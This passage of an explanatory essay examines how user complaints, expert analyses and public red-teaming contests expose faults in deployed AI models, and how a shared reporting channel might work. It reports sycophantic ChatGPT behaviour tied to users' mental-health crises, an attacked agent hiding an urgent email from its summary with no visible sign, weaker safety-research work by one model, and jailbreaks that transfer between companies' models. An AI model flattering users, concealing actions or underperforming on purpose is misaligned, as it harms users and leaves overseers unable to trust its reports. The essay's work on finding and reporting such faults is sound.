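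The correction also took much longer than five days if we count from the first warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The version OpenAI restored in April dated from late March and was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. ChatGPT did not get a less flattering default model until August, about five months after the emails.

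The New York Times identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). Nine were hospitalized, and three died. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It couldn't rely on complaints either, because users who believe a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe are unlikely to report that it is flattering them.

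### A fault that Anthropic couldn't reproduce

Complaints are harder to act on when the fault is less obvious. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its programming agent, had got worse. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced it to three changes:

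- a lower default level of reasoning, from March 4 to April 7
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, from March 26 to April 10
- an instruction to write less, from April 16 to April 20

The bug affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic did not catch it in code reviews, automated tests or its own use of the product. Real users do leave sessions idle, and when there are enough users, somebody will run into almost any unusual combination of circumstances.

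The most thorough complaint came from an expert, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, who published an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions. Incidents such as Claude giving up early had risen from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026). Anthropic said users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

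Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case in early August 2025, when users' complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't reported, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A user who reports a conversation therefore also gives the company evidence it might not otherwise be able to see.

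### What large numbers can and can't find

Users are good at finding faults that depend on an unusual situation, a less common language or a kind of work that no tester thought of. But someone has to spot the pattern in their reports. A one-in-a-million failure might affect about 1,200 ChatGPT users a week. If one in a thousand of them reported it, OpenAI would get about one report a week, mixed in with the other complaints it receives.

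Users also can't report what they don't notice. In most scenarios of the later Gray Swan contest, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it. In one, the agent marked an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and left it out of its inbox summary, which would have looked normal to the user.

Other faults are visible only when someone compares many conversations. A person whose loan application is refused doesn't see how the model treated other applicants. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research could likewise be measured only across many matched tasks. Laurenzo's analysis shows that a customer with thousands of sessions can make some of these comparisons, but most users have only their own chats.

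The public also can't see the activations of closed models, and rarely gets access to models that companies haven't released. Gray Swan's 2025 contest included several unreleased models, with their names hidden, so companies can let the public test some of them. But the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research and had no customers who could have complained.

### Where to send a report

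A person who finds a flaw now has to work out which company to tell and whether its bounty covers the problem. A shared reporting channel would help because models from different companies often have the same weaknesses, so telling only one company could leave the others exposed. When Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other companies' models, between 44 and 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model.

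Gray Swan's contest had a limited shared channel. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received all of them. This was a sensible compromise, because working attacks could be misused, but the channel covered only attacks found in the contest.

DEF CON tried a broader kind of flaw report in 2024. Participants looked for undocumented faults in a language model, and judges reviewed their reports, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. *To Err is AI* (2024), written partly by staff of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence who handled the reports, describes six difficulties, including the software for filing reports, the work of judging them and the quality of the documentation. Judges need documentation to know what a model is supposed to do before they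 call its behaviour a flaw. That was easy to establish in the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI had already published a rule that its models should not be sycophantic.

Testers also need legal protection, such as the "safe harbor" that Longpre and others proposed. OpenAI's safety bounty is a small step toward this, because it gives outsiders an official way to report problems that aren't security flaws. But OpenAI decides which problems count, and a tester who signs the non-disclosure agreement for the biology bounty gives up some freedom to tell the public what they find.

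A shared channel would also need a lot of staff. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users sent in a report each week, reading the 120,000 reports at five minutes each would take 250 people working full time. That is more than the 222 FTEs McAleese counted at interpretability and evaluation organisations. AI could sort the reports first, as it did in the contests, but experts would still have to check the sorting and investigate the serious cases.
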